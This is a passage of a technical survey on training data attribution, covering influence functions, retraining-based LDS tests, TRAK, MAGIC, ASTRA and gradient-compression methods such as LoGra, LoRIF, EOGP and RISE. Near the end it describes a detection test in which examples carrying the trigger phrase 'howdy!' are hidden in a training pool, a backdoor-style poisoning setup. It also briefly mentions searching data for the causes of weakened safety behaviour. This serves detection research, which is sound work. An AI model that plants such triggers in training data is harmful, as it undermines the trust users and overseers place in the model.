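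If the average of $g g^\top$ over the training examples equals $G$, those eigenvalues are $\mu_i/(\mu_i + \lambda)$, the terms of the effective dimension. In the example they are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09. Keeping the first two leaves an error of 0.59, or 24% of the total, and keeping three leaves 4%. Projecting the half-whitened gradients onto a random two-dimensional subspace would leave 50% on average. PCA's advantage over random projection depends on how unequal the eigenvalues are, and it disappears if they are all equal.

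Unlike random projection, PCA needs a sample of gradients in advance and must store the directions it finds. PCA is also optimal only on average over training examples, so an unusual document whose gradient lies mostly outside the leading components would receive scores close to zero for every query. A random projection is not biased toward typical examples in this way. Exact PCA on full gradients is impractical for a language model, and Heo and colleagues' compression method, EOGP, approximates it by selecting directions with EK-FAC and then applying PCA to the coordinates that remain.

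## Experiments that check influence scores by retraining

Theorems about projection and inversion compare an approximate influence score with an exact one. Experiments are needed to determine whether even the exact score predicts the effect of training data. Researchers remove part of the data, retrain the model and compare its new outputs with the predictions.

### The linear datamodeling score

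Removing one example from a large dataset changes a model so little that random differences between training runs can hide the effect, so most tests remove many examples at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the LDS for such tests. For one query with output $f$, the test works as follows:

1. Draw random sets $R_1, \dots, R_m$ of training examples to remove.
2. Retrain the model without each set and record the actual change $\Delta_j$ in $f$.
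3. Predict each change by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples, $\hat\Delta_j = \sum_{z \in R_j} \mathcal I(z)$.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the predicted changes with the order of the actual ones.

A method's LDS is the average of this correlation over many queries. Suppose that four training examples A, B, C and D have scores of 4, 2, 1 and −3, and that retraining without four different pairs gives these results:

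| Removed | Predicted change | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 0.09 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.03 |
| A and D | 1 | 0.05 |
| C and D | −2 | −0.01 |

The two orders differ only in the middle two pairs, which are each one rank out of place, so Spearman's formula gives $1 - 6(1^2 + 1^2)/(4 \cdot 15) = 0.8$.

LDS uses only ranks, so a method can score well and still get the size of every effect wrong. LDS also treats effects as additive. If two training examples are duplicates, removing either one may change nothing while removing both changes a lot, and a sum of separate scores can't represent this.

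Noise between training runs limits how high LDS can go. Two runs on the same data give different outputs if they start from different random parameters or see the data in a different order. Let $S^2$ be the variance in the output that comes from the choice of subset, and $\sigma^2$ the variance between runs on the same subset. If researchers average $r$ runs per subset, even a perfect prediction of the expected output has a correlation with the measured average of only

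$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2}{S^2 + \sigma^2/r}} .$$

If $\sigma^2$ is four times $S^2$, this ceiling is 0.45 with one run and 0.75 with five. An LDS of 0.4 could therefore be nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on the noise. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data, or 500 training runs per test.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, eliminate the noise by using the same initial parameters and data order in every run. The highest possible LDS is then 1, but the test covers only how this particular run would have turned out with different data. The resulting LDS is therefore not comparable with one that averages over random seeds.

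### Four ways to apply the inverse curvature

An influence score requires the solution $x$ of $(G + \lambda I)\,x = b$, where $b$ is the query gradient. LiSSA, the repeated step that Koh and Liang used in 2017, sums a Neumann series, the matrix version of a geometric series. After $J$ steps of size $\alpha$, it multiplies the component of $b$ along a direction with curvature $\mu$ by

$$\frac{1 - \bigl(1 - \alpha(\mu + \lambda)\bigr)^J}{\mu + \lambda} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\mu + \lambda + 1/(\alpha J)} .$$

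Stopping early, after $J$ steps, therefore acts like extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. Suppose the damped curvature $\mu + \lambda$ ranges from 0.01 to 90 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the weights in the steep directions are correct, but the weight in the flattest direction is 9.5 instead of 100. Bringing that weight within 1% of its correct value takes about 46,000 steps.

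A larger $\alpha$ would speed this up, but the iteration diverges if $\alpha$ is too large for the steepest direction. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that the best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1 across four small test problems, and that LDS was very sensitive to the step size. They also point out that in some published comparisons LiSSA did worse than a plain inner product of gradients, which ignores curvature.

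Conjugate gradients (CG) chooses its own step sizes. Write $A = G + \lambda I$, and start with $x = 0$ and $r = p = b$, where $r$ is the remaining error $b - Ax$ and $p$ the search direction. Each step computes

$$a = \frac{r^\top r}{p^\top A p}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + a\,p, \qquad r' = r - a\,Ap, \qquad p \leftarrow r' + \frac{r'^\top r'}{r^\top r}\, p ,$$

and then replaces $r$ with $r'$. For the matrix with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ and $b = (1, 0)$, the first step gives $x = (0.5, 0)$ and the second gives $(0.6, -0.2)$, the exact solution. The number of steps grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest damped curvature, whereas LiSSA's grows with the ratio itself.

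CG's speed depends on using the same matrix at every step. If each product uses a different small batch, the search directions are no longer conjugate, and errors can build up. CG therefore needs products over the whole training set, or at least one large fixed sample. It is also sensitive to damping. In one test from the 2025 hyperparameter study, Wang, Deng and colleagues tripled the LDS of CG-based scores by raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01.

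In 2022, Andrea Schioppa and colleagues proposed using the Arnoldi iteration, which for a symmetric matrix is equivalent to the Lanczos method. It finds the eigenvectors $v_i$ with the largest eigenvalues $\mu_i$, after which the score of a training gradient $g$ is approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(v_i^\top b)(v_i^\top g)}{\mu_i} .$$

The Arnoldi-based method uses the same eigenvectors for every query and reduces each gradient to $k$ numbers. But it discards the directions to which the inverse gives the most weight. For curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and damping of 1, the correct weights are about 0.01, 0.09, 0.5 and 0.9, so keeping the two leading eigenvectors keeps only the directions with the two smallest weights. In tests by Park and colleagues, Arnoldi-based scores predicted the results of retraining much less well than TRAK scores did.

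An experiment by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues indicates that the discarded directions matter. They solved for $x$ in small networks trained on images of digits and clothing, then projected the solution onto directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.00001. The LDS was much lower at high thresholds. It also kept rising after the solver had converged in the steep directions and was still converging in flatter ones. Heavy damping, which allows a smaller projection, can therefore make a score less predictive.

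Their own method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner for LiSSA. If $P$ is the EK-FAC approximation of $G$, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,(P + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\bigl[(\tilde G + \lambda I)\,x - b\bigr],$$

where $\tilde G$ is the curvature on a fresh batch of data and $\tilde\lambda$ the preconditioner's own damping. Starting from zero with $\alpha = 1$ and $\tilde\lambda = \lambda$, the first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer. Further steps remove EK-FAC's structural error, because the solution of the equation does not depend on $P$.

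Preconditioning also removes most of the difference in convergence speed between steep and flat directions. Suppose that EK-FAC has the right eigenvectors and estimates every damped curvature to within a factor of two. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the error then shrinks by at least a quarter at each step in every direction. In practice, noise from the batches requires smaller steps. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.01$ in four different problems, and ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps. ASTRA still needs a separate run for each new query, and it works only on layers that EK-FAC can handle.

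ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many of the settings tested, and averaging over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. Its advantage over EK-FAC was largest for ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, where the averaged scores had an LDS of 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for convolutional layers, such as that derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated. Since the two methods used the same damping and the same retrained models, the difference measures how much solving the linear system less accurately lowers the LDS.

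### TRAK

TRAK replaces the network with a model for which removing data is easy to analyse. For a classifier, let $p$ be the probability of the correct class and take $f = \log\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$ as the output. The loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-f})$, which is the loss of logistic regression. The method has five steps:

1. Replace $f$ with its tangent at the trained parameters. Training then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(z_i)$.
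2. Project each gradient to a short random vector $\phi_i$ with $d$ entries.
3. Compute the scores $\tau_i = \phi^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i\,(1 - p_i)$, where $\phi$ is the projected query gradient and the rows of $\Phi$ are the $\phi_i$. This approximates the effect of leaving out example $i$ and refitting the regression.
4. Average over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data.
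5. Set the smallest scores to zero and shrink the others slightly, since a typical prediction depends on few examples.

A positive score here means the example raises $f$. The factor $1 - p_i$ gives little weight to examples the model already classifies with confidence.

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Using 20 models and 20 minutes on one graphics processor, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.271. Influence functions took 20,000 minutes and reached 0.037. On the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK reached 0.416 and influence functions reached 0.114. According to Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, these tests compare TRAK with a poorly converged solver, so they provide little evidence about influence functions computed accurately.

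Much of TRAK's success came from averaging over models. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.096 with one model and about 0.5 with 100. The inverse matrix was just as important, since leaving it out reduced the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056. *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) reports that random projection of this kind was still among the strongest baselines.

Using a larger projection in TRAK without adjusting the damping can lower the LDS, probably because a small projection adds damping of its own. Park and colleagues found that the LDS peaked at a larger projection when they averaged more models. Averaging reduces the noise that damping would otherwise suppress, which allows a larger projection.

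Wang, Deng and colleagues found that LoGra, a method that uses Kronecker-structured projections, also became more sensitive to damping as its projections grew. Comparing projection sizes at one fixed damping value therefore mixes the effect of compression with the effect of poorly chosen damping. They tuned the damping using 50 retrained models per test, which requires too much computation for most users, so they also developed a rule for choosing it without retraining.

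Tong and colleagues analysed which of TRAK's approximations causes the most error. Under their bounds, the error from the tangent approximation can be as large as the influence itself, while the error from the leave-one-out formula in step 3 is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt N$ for $N$ training examples. The exact ranking of training examples is therefore unreliable, even before projection adds its own errors. The proofs do not cover most of the networks in these experiments, which have more parameters than training examples.

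### Differentiating through training

MAGIC avoids the inverse altogether by treating the whole training run as one long function of the weights on the training examples. Consider plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$. Let $\Delta_t$ be the derivative of the final output with respect to the parameters at step $t$. Starting from the query gradient $\Delta_T$, the algorithm works backwards through training:

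$$\Delta_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}, \qquad \mathcal I(z) = \eta \sum_{t} \Delta_{t+1}^\top \nabla_\theta L_t(z) .$$

$H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step $t$, so each backward step takes one Hessian-vector product. The sum covers the steps at which training used $z$. $L_t$ is the loss evaluated at the parameters from step $t$.

If the Hessian and gradients stayed constant, the sum would be the Neumann series that LiSSA computes, and a long enough run would give $H^{-1}$. The classical influence score is thus a simplified version of MAGIC's, based on the assumption that all of training took place near the final parameters.

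A two-step run with one parameter shows how the scores compare with retraining. The run starts at $\theta = 0$ with $\eta = 0.5$. Example A has loss $\tfrac12(\theta - 2)^2$ and moves $\theta$ to 1. Example B has loss $\tfrac12(\theta - 4)^2$ and moves it to 2.5. The output is the final $\theta$, so $\Delta_2 = 1$ and B's score is $0.5 \times (1 - 4) = -1.5$. One step back, $\Delta_1 = 0.5$, and A's score is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0 - 2) = -0.5$. Retraining gives 1 without B and 2 without A, so each score matches the change in the output exactly. Without either example, $\theta$ stays at 0, a change of −2.5, but the scores add up to −2 because the derivative, though exact, is being used for a large change.

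Working backwards through training requires the parameters at every step, which would take far too much storage for a large model. REPLAY, the algorithm underlying MAGIC, stores only a few checkpoints and recomputes the rest, as *GUILD* (2026) explains in applying MAGIC to imitation learning, where the training examples are demonstrations. For $T$ training steps, REPLAY needs memory for about $\log T$ checkpoints and roughly $T \log T$ extra steps.

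To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the data and held all training randomness fixed. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier method reached 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. MAGIC's LDS for this model was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes caused by removing data, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude.

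Part of this advantage comes from the test, which keeps the initialization and data order fixed. TRAK and EK-FAC do not follow the particular run, so they cannot predict how these choices interact with the deletion. To predict how a new model would behave on average, a user would have to repeat MAGIC for several seeds.

MAGIC has two further limitations. First, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 takes only about 15 minutes, but TRAK and EK-FAC need roughly the same compute for a thousand queries as for one. Second, training must respond smoothly to the example weights, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes don't meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training usually fix the problem, but the scores then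 exclude the effect of the data used in those steps.

### Separating the sources of error

Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between influence scores and retraining into five parts. Three of them, which come from starting at the trained parameters, damping and incomplete convergence, arise because influence scores estimate a different quantity from the effect of retraining. The other two are errors in estimating that quantity. Linearization error comes from treating a full deletion as a tiny change in weight, and solver error comes from solving the linear system inexactly. For most of their networks, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the other three parts.

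ASTRA's results seem to contradict this, since a better solver more than doubled the LDS for ResNet-9, but the experiments differ. Bae and colleagues removed individual examples, while the ASTRA experiments removed half the data and averaged over random seeds, which reduces the effect of where a particular run ended. EK-FAC's assumptions also cause more solver error than remains in an iterative method that has nearly converged.

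*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) treats the influence scores for $k$ queries and $N$ training examples as a $k \times N$ matrix $Y$. MAGIC computes one row of $Y$ per backward pass through training. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass that starts from a sum of query gradients with weights $z$ returns the sum of the rows with the same weights, $z^\top Y$. A forward pass through training then gives the inner product of this result with every row. With $B$ such pairs of passes, the method can project all $k$ rows onto a $B$-dimensional subspace, much as in randomized SVD.

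The experiments tested two ways of choosing the weights $z$. MAGE uses the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of inner products between query gradients, which keeps the total squared error in $Y$ small. SPELL first rescales the queries, using running estimates of the lengths of their rows, so that a few queries with strong influences do not dominate. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries after removing 1% of the data. The low-rank methods used 100 backward passes.

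| Estimate of the influence matrix | ResNet-9, 10 million parameters | Language model, 92 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, from 500 backward passes | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| Rank-100 SVD of the rescaled exact matrix | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Random combinations of queries | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.34 | 0.43 |

All the rows use the same retrained models, so the differences between them come only from the linear algebra. For ResNet-9, linearization accounts for the drop from 1 to 0.91. Restricting the matrix to rank 100 causes a much larger drop, even with directions chosen from the exact matrix, and choosing them without that matrix causes a small further drop. Linearization matters more for larger deletions. With 5% of the data removed, the exact scores fell to 0.78 for ResNet-9 but stayed at 0.996 for the language model.

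MAGE's result shows that Frobenius error can be a misleading measure of accuracy. For ResNet-9, its relative Frobenius error was 0.16, so it captured 97% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, yet random combinations of queries gave a higher LDS. The Frobenius norm mostly reflects the queries with the longest rows, whereas LDS counts all queries equally. Chen and colleagues show that, when the exact scores predict retraining well, the LDS for a single query is roughly the square root of the captured share of its row's squared length. Capturing a quarter of the squared length then gives an LDS of about 0.5.

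### Sampling parameters instead of inverting curvature

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse with random sampling. They define a probability distribution over parameters $\theta$ near the trained values $\theta^\star$,

$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i L(z_i;\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^\star \rVert^2\Bigr),$$

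and ask how the average of $f$ under this distribution changes when one example gets more weight. A standard identity from statistical physics gives the answer as $-\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(L(z), f\bigr)$. If an example's loss and the query's loss tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary, the example supports the query.

The covariance is estimated by running Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise and a pull towards $\theta^\star$. Recording the losses on all training examples and queries at each sampled $\theta$ takes only forward passes.

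When the loss is quadratic, this method's samples are Gaussian with covariance $(H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss. To first order, the covariance of two losses is then the damped influence score $q^\top (H + \gamma I)^{-1} g$. Each independent sample gives one entry of a random projection of the half-whitened gradients, so the error falls as one over the square root of the number of samples. Real loss surfaces are not quadratic, and the covariance also includes higher-order effects that the classical score omits.

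The method avoids EK-FAC's structural error and works for any differentiable architecture, but it can be biased because Langevin dynamics may not sample the intended distribution in a neural network, where the usual convergence guarantees can fail. There is also no rigorous way to choose $\gamma$ or the temperature, which sets how widely the parameters vary, although both are part of the score's definition. Kreer and colleagues report that their scores match the best classical approximations in retraining experiments and often outperform strong ones. They consider the method most efficient for a few queries or for scores between individual tokens, since one set of samples gives the scores for all token pairs. EK-FAC's initial computation is easier to justify when there are many queries.

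### The size of the models tested

Almost all of this evidence comes from small networks. ResNet-9 has about 10 million parameters, and most of the language models have around 100 million. Gemma-2B is by far the largest, but it was trained with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged. Most of the language experiments also concern fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues, for example, attributed outputs to 2,048 fine-tuning examples and took the pretrained model as given. These tests do not measure how well influence scores predict the effect of removing documents from pretraining.

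The compute needed for retraining limits these experiments. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-2 to test their scores on one dataset, and nobody can pretrain a frontier model that many times. Heo and colleagues also retrained only GPT-2. For models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they instead compared their compressed scores with uncompressed EK-FAC scores.

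## Compressed gradients tested on models with billions of parameters

When retraining would take too much compute, researchers can compare compressed influence scores with uncompressed ones. They pick perhaps a thousand training examples, compute the uncompressed scores once, and check whether the compressed scores rank the examples in the same order.

A test that compares compressed scores with uncompressed ones measures how closely they match, but the uncompressed score is itself an approximation of an example's effect. Where that score is wrong, a faithful compression repeats the mistake. If a compressed score predicted the results of retraining better than the uncompressed score does, the test would still count every difference between them as an error.

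Heo and colleagues chose EK-FAC scores as their reference because EK-FAC predicted retraining best on GPT-2 among the methods they tried that scale to billions of parameters. They report the Spearman correlation over all candidate examples and NDCG@20, which measures how many of the reference's top 20 examples also appear in the compressed top 20, with more weight on earlier positions. NDCG@20 is 0.65 if only the first ten places hold examples from the reference's top 20, and 0.35 if only the last ten do.

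On GPT-2, these measures could be checked against LDS, which requires retraining. Across 28 combinations of method and storage budget, the rank correlation with LDS was 0.95 for NDCG@20 and 0.84 for agreement over the whole list. These results are good support for using EK-FAC as a stand-in, but they come from one small model, and EK-FAC itself was one of the 28 combinations.

Heo and colleagues are the only developers of the methods below who ran this comparison on models with billions of parameters. The others relied on smaller models, on substitutes for retraining, or on reading the retrieved documents.

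### Sketches that suit the hardware

Some fast Hadamard projections fetch entries from scattered memory locations, which is very slow on certain chips. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) timed one such projection on a GPT-2 gradient. It took 0.12 seconds on a graphics processor and 9 seconds on a TPU, Google's AI chip.

Schioppa's remedy, a sketch called AFFD, works as follows:

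1. Flip the sign of each gradient entry at random.
2. Multiply by a Hadamard matrix with shuffled rows.
3. Multiply each entry by its own random Gaussian number.
4. Multiply by a second Hadamard matrix, this time with shuffled columns.
5. Keep the first $d$ entries and rescale them.

A large Hadamard matrix is a Kronecker product of small ones, and AFFD saves lookups by shuffling only the small ones. For a matrix with a million rows built from two factors of about a thousand rows each, this takes about 2,000 lookups instead of a million.

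Schioppa also tested two simpler versions. AFJL leaves out step 4, and QK replaces the whole procedure with a Kronecker product of small random orthogonal matrices. On the TPU, AFFD took 134 milliseconds, AFJL 89 and QK 64. On the graphics processor, none was much faster than the older projection, and AFFD was slower, but all three used less than half the memory. Their running time barely depends on $d$. TRAK's dense projection took 0.36 seconds for 4,096 entries and 15.5 seconds for 262,144, while AFFD took about 0.21 seconds in both cases.

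QK, the fastest sketch, was also the least accurate at a given size. To reach a correlation above 0.99 with the inner products of full gradients, AFFD needed 8,192 entries, AFJL 32,768 and QK 131,072. This fits the theory, which gives weaker guarantees for Kronecker-structured projections such as QK. The test used plain inner products without inverse curvature, so 8,192 entries may not be enough for an influence score.

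### Projecting before the gradient exists

AFFD runs fastest when the full gradient is in memory. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, avoid storing the full gradient by using LoGra, which applies a Kronecker projection $P_A \otimes P_S$ to each linear layer. For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 projected entries, the projection matrices take 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for a dense projection.

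LoGra is easy to add to existing training code. It gives each layer a side branch, so that the layer computes

$$s = Wa + P_S^\top B\, P_A\, a ,$$

where $B$ is a small matrix of zeros. The branch contributes nothing to the output, but the gradient with respect to $B$ is $(P_S\delta)(P_A a)^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to $s$. This is exactly the projected gradient, so ordinary backpropagation delivers it. The projections can be random, or they can consist of the leading eigenvectors of the two K-FAC factors.

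Choe and colleagues ran LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a dataset of a billion tokens. LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC influence and used a fifth of the GPU memory. Much of the speed comes from reading stored gradients instead of recomputing them for each batch of queries. They tested accuracy by retraining small models, but for the 8-billion-parameter model they instead judged the top-ranked documents by their resemblance to the model's output.

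Short texts may not need compression. The software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) can store the activations and output gradients of every token and compute exact gradient inner products from them. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, this takes less space than storing the gradient when the text has fewer than $MP/(M+P)$ tokens, or 2,048 tokens for a square layer of width 4,096. In that layer, a 512-token text takes a quarter of the gradient's space, which is still far more than a sketch takes.

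In *GRASS*, Hu and colleagues speed up the projection by first discarding most of the numbers. Their method for linear layers, FactGraSS, keeps a random subset of the entries of $a$ and of $\delta$, forms a small gradient matrix from them, and compresses it with a sparse projection. A variant learns which entries to keep, aiming to preserve gradient inner products.

How well a random subset of gradient entries works depends on the model. On GPT-2, with 4,096 numbers per layer, keeping random entries without further projection gave an LDS of 0.239, compared with 0.236 for FactGraSS and 0.234 for LoGra. On a small transformer trained on piano music, with 8,192 numbers in total, random entries alone gave 0.147, while a sparse projection of the whole gradient gave 0.386. Combining the two, as the original GraSS does, gave 0.341.

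On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FactGraSS compressed about 74,000 tokens per second, compared with 27,000 for LoGra. Computing and saving the gradients was only 18% faster overall, because backpropagation takes most of the time. The only evidence of accuracy at this size is one example. For the prompt "To improve data privacy," FactGraSS retrieved a passage about jailed journalists that mentioned the privacy policies of news sites. Hu and colleagues picked this passage from the top ten results after filtering out irrelevant outliers.

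### LoRIF: low-rank storage

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) store only a low-rank approximation $uv^\top$ of LoGra's projected gradient, which is a small matrix for each layer. A 32 × 32 matrix has 1,024 entries, while its rank-1 version needs only the 64 entries of $u$ and $v$. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports these sizes for a later method that builds on LoRIF to search training data for the causes of weakened safety behaviour. Li and colleagues found that, for the same storage, a rank-1 version of a larger projection predicts the results of retraining better than a higher-rank version of a smaller one.

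Larger projections make the curvature matrix too big to invert directly. LoRIF therefore applies randomized SVD to the stacked training gradients and keeps $r$ singular values $\sigma_i$, with their right singular vectors as the columns of $V$. The damped inverse is then

$$(G + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac1\lambda \left( I - V \operatorname{diag}\!\Bigl(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda}\Bigr) V^\top \right) .$$

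As in a damped Nyström approximation, discarded directions get too much weight. The resulting error is limited because training gradients have only small components along the weakest directions. On GPT-2, LDS levelled off while $r$ was still far below the full dimension, even though the spectrum was only moderately concentrated.

The GPT-2 test used 500 copies of the 124-million-parameter model trained from scratch. LoGra had an LDS of 0.214 with 144 GiB of stored gradients, and LoRIF almost matched it (0.207) with 17 GiB. With more than 500 GiB each, LoGra reached 0.312 and LoRIF 0.343. Uncompressed EK-FAC scores were still more accurate, with an LDS of 0.394, but took 20 hours to compute, compared with under five minutes for LoRIF.

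For larger models, Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score. They trained the finished model for one more step on the examples a method ranked highest for a query, then measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. On GPT-2, this score tracked LDS closely for gradient-based methods. But it favors examples that would help the finished model now, which aren't necessarily the ones that mattered during training.

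On Olmo3-7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, LoGra had a tail-patch score of 0.55% using 1,639 GiB of storage. LoRIF scored 0.50% with 81 GiB, a twentieth of the storage, and 0.99% with 647 GiB. On Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million examples, LoGra scored 0.18% with 1,815 GiB, and LoRIF scored 0.26% with 334 GiB and 0.39% with 1,335 GiB. LoRIF's gains probably come mostly from its larger projections, since it did slightly worse than LoGra when both used the same projection size. The two methods also set their damping differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of projection size.

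### EOGP: many directions, one bit each

Heo and colleagues' method, EOGP, spends its storage on more directions instead of on precision. It treats each linear layer of the attention and feed-forward blocks separately:

1. Express the gradient in the EK-FAC basis, keep the 262,144 directions with the highest curvature, and divide each coordinate by the square root of its damped curvature (half-whitening).
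2. Reduce these coordinates to between 256 and 8,192 with PCA fitted to 10,000 training examples.
3. Store only the sign of each remaining coordinate, plus one number for their average size.

Query gradients go through the first two steps and keep full precision. An average layer in the 32-billion-parameter model has about 70 million weights, so 2,048 coordinates works out to about one per 34,000 weights.

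When gradient coordinates are rounded to their signs, the rounding errors partly cancel in an inner product because it sums over many coordinates. Suppose the coordinates are $(3, -2, 1, -4)$. Their average size is 2.5, so EOGP stores the equivalent of $(2.5, -2.5, 2.5, -2.5)$. For the query $(2, -1, 1, -1)$, the exact score is 13 and the one-bit score is 12.5. If the coordinates were independent Gaussians of equal variance, exact and one-bit scores would have a correlation of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. Sixteen signs fit in the space of one 16-bit coordinate.

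The trick fails when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. For example, the signs of $(100, 1, 1, 1)$ don't show that only the first entry matters. Heo and colleagues suggest that half-whitening helps by evening out the coordinates' sizes. In theory, the average squared size of a half-whitened coordinate is close to 1 in every direction whose curvature is well above the damping.

Their measurements on GPT-2 fit this explanation. For EOGP, the median correlation between one-bit and 16-bit scores was 0.89 to 0.92. For LoGra with random projections, it fell from 0.60 to 0.09 as the number of coordinates grew, and with K-FAC eigenvectors it became negative. How well one-bit storage preserves the scores therefore depends on the representation.

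Heo and colleagues first compared EOGP with retraining, using GPT-2 and 100 random halves of a small Wikipedia dataset. An uncompressed gradient took up 162 MB, and the compressed versions were limited to 12, 24, 96, 384 or 1,536 KB. With 96 KB, EOGP had a higher LDS than LoGra, GraSS or LoRIF with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, it came close to uncompressed K-FAC. They also retrained the model without the 50 to 300 examples that each method ranked as most influential. Removing EOGP's top-ranked examples damaged the model's predictions more than removing those of the other methods.

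The second experiment used fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, whose uncompressed gradients take up between 2 and 62 GB. Fidelity was measured against the EK-FAC ranking of 1,000 training examples for each of 100 queries. EOGP stored less than 16 KB per example and was competitive with LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF, which used more than 100 times as much storage. On the 32-billion-parameter model, EOGP's fidelity was still rising at the largest budgets, so compression was losing information even at those sizes.

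EOGP uses the same EK-FAC curvature as the reference, which could give it an unfair advantage. Heo and colleagues tested this by giving LoGra and GraSS the same half-whitening on the 7-billion-parameter model. Both still performed much worse than EOGP, and generally worse than their original versions. The pool of 1,000 examples is a more serious limitation, because the top 20 make up 2% of the candidates. Among millions of documents, the top 20 would be a far smaller fraction, and small errors in the scores of many ordinary documents could push them off the list.

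The storage figures also leave out the PCA matrices, which all the examples share. For the 32-billion-parameter model with 2,048 coordinates per layer, these matrices take up 481 GB, while each example takes up 116 KB. The examples take up more space than the matrices only in collections of more than about four million.

### Can part of the network stand in for the whole?

Before such methods existed, researchers often saved memory by using the gradient of a single layer. Some recommended the last layer and others the token embeddings, which turn each input token into a vector. Schioppa compared single-layer scores with full-gradient inner products on GPT-2. The correlation was 0.16 for the token embeddings and between 0.38 and 0.90 for the other layers tested. For BART, another language model, no layer exceeded 0.91. A sketch of the whole GPT-2 gradient with 8,192 entries reached 0.98. Schioppa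 concludes that practitioners should avoid layer selection.

The full inner product is a sum with one term per layer, and these terms can have opposite signs, so a single layer may rank examples quite differently from the sum. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) reject an earlier argument for using the embeddings and find that middle attention layers give better estimates, which agrees with the pattern in Schioppa's GPT-2 results.

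*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces RISE, which, by contrast, uses only the output layer. This layer turns the final hidden state $h$ into a score for each possible next token. For one token, the layer's gradient is $r h^\top$, where $r$ is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct token. A forward pass supplies both vectors, so RISE needs no backpropagation.

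Most entries of $r$ are close to zero, and those for the 128 most likely tokens and the correct one account for 99.6% of its squared length. RISE keeps only the entries for such tokens, compresses $r$ and $h$ separately with sparse random projections, and sums their products over the text. It does the same with $W^\top r$, where $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix. This version treats errors on tokens with similar vectors as similar, so it can match a paraphrase that shares few words with the query. RISE also scales the compressed vectors to unit length, so a token the model predicted almost perfectly counts as much as one it got badly wrong.

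Ran and colleagues justify using the output layer by the size of its gradient. In OLMo-32B, the squared length of that gradient was up to 27.8 times that of an average transformer layer. But in large models the output layer typically accounts for only about 30% of the total squared length, so RISE leaves out the other 70%.

They tested whether RISE could find labelled examples. In one task, they hid 438 examples containing the trigger phrase "howdy!" in a pool of 5,000 and used model outputs that included it as queries. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every labelled example ranks above all the others. For the top five results on OLMo-3-32B, RISE scored between 0.96 and 0.99 with 1 to 8 KB per example. TrackStar, which compresses gradients from across the network, scored 0.38.

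The advantage was less consistent on other tasks. On Pythia-6.9B, RISE scored 0.998 on the trigger task, but TrackStar scored higher on separating financial from medical text (0.925 versus 0.909), and RapidIn, another full-gradient method, scored higher on finding good text among junk (0.854 versus 0.830). RISE had the best average mainly because of the trigger task.

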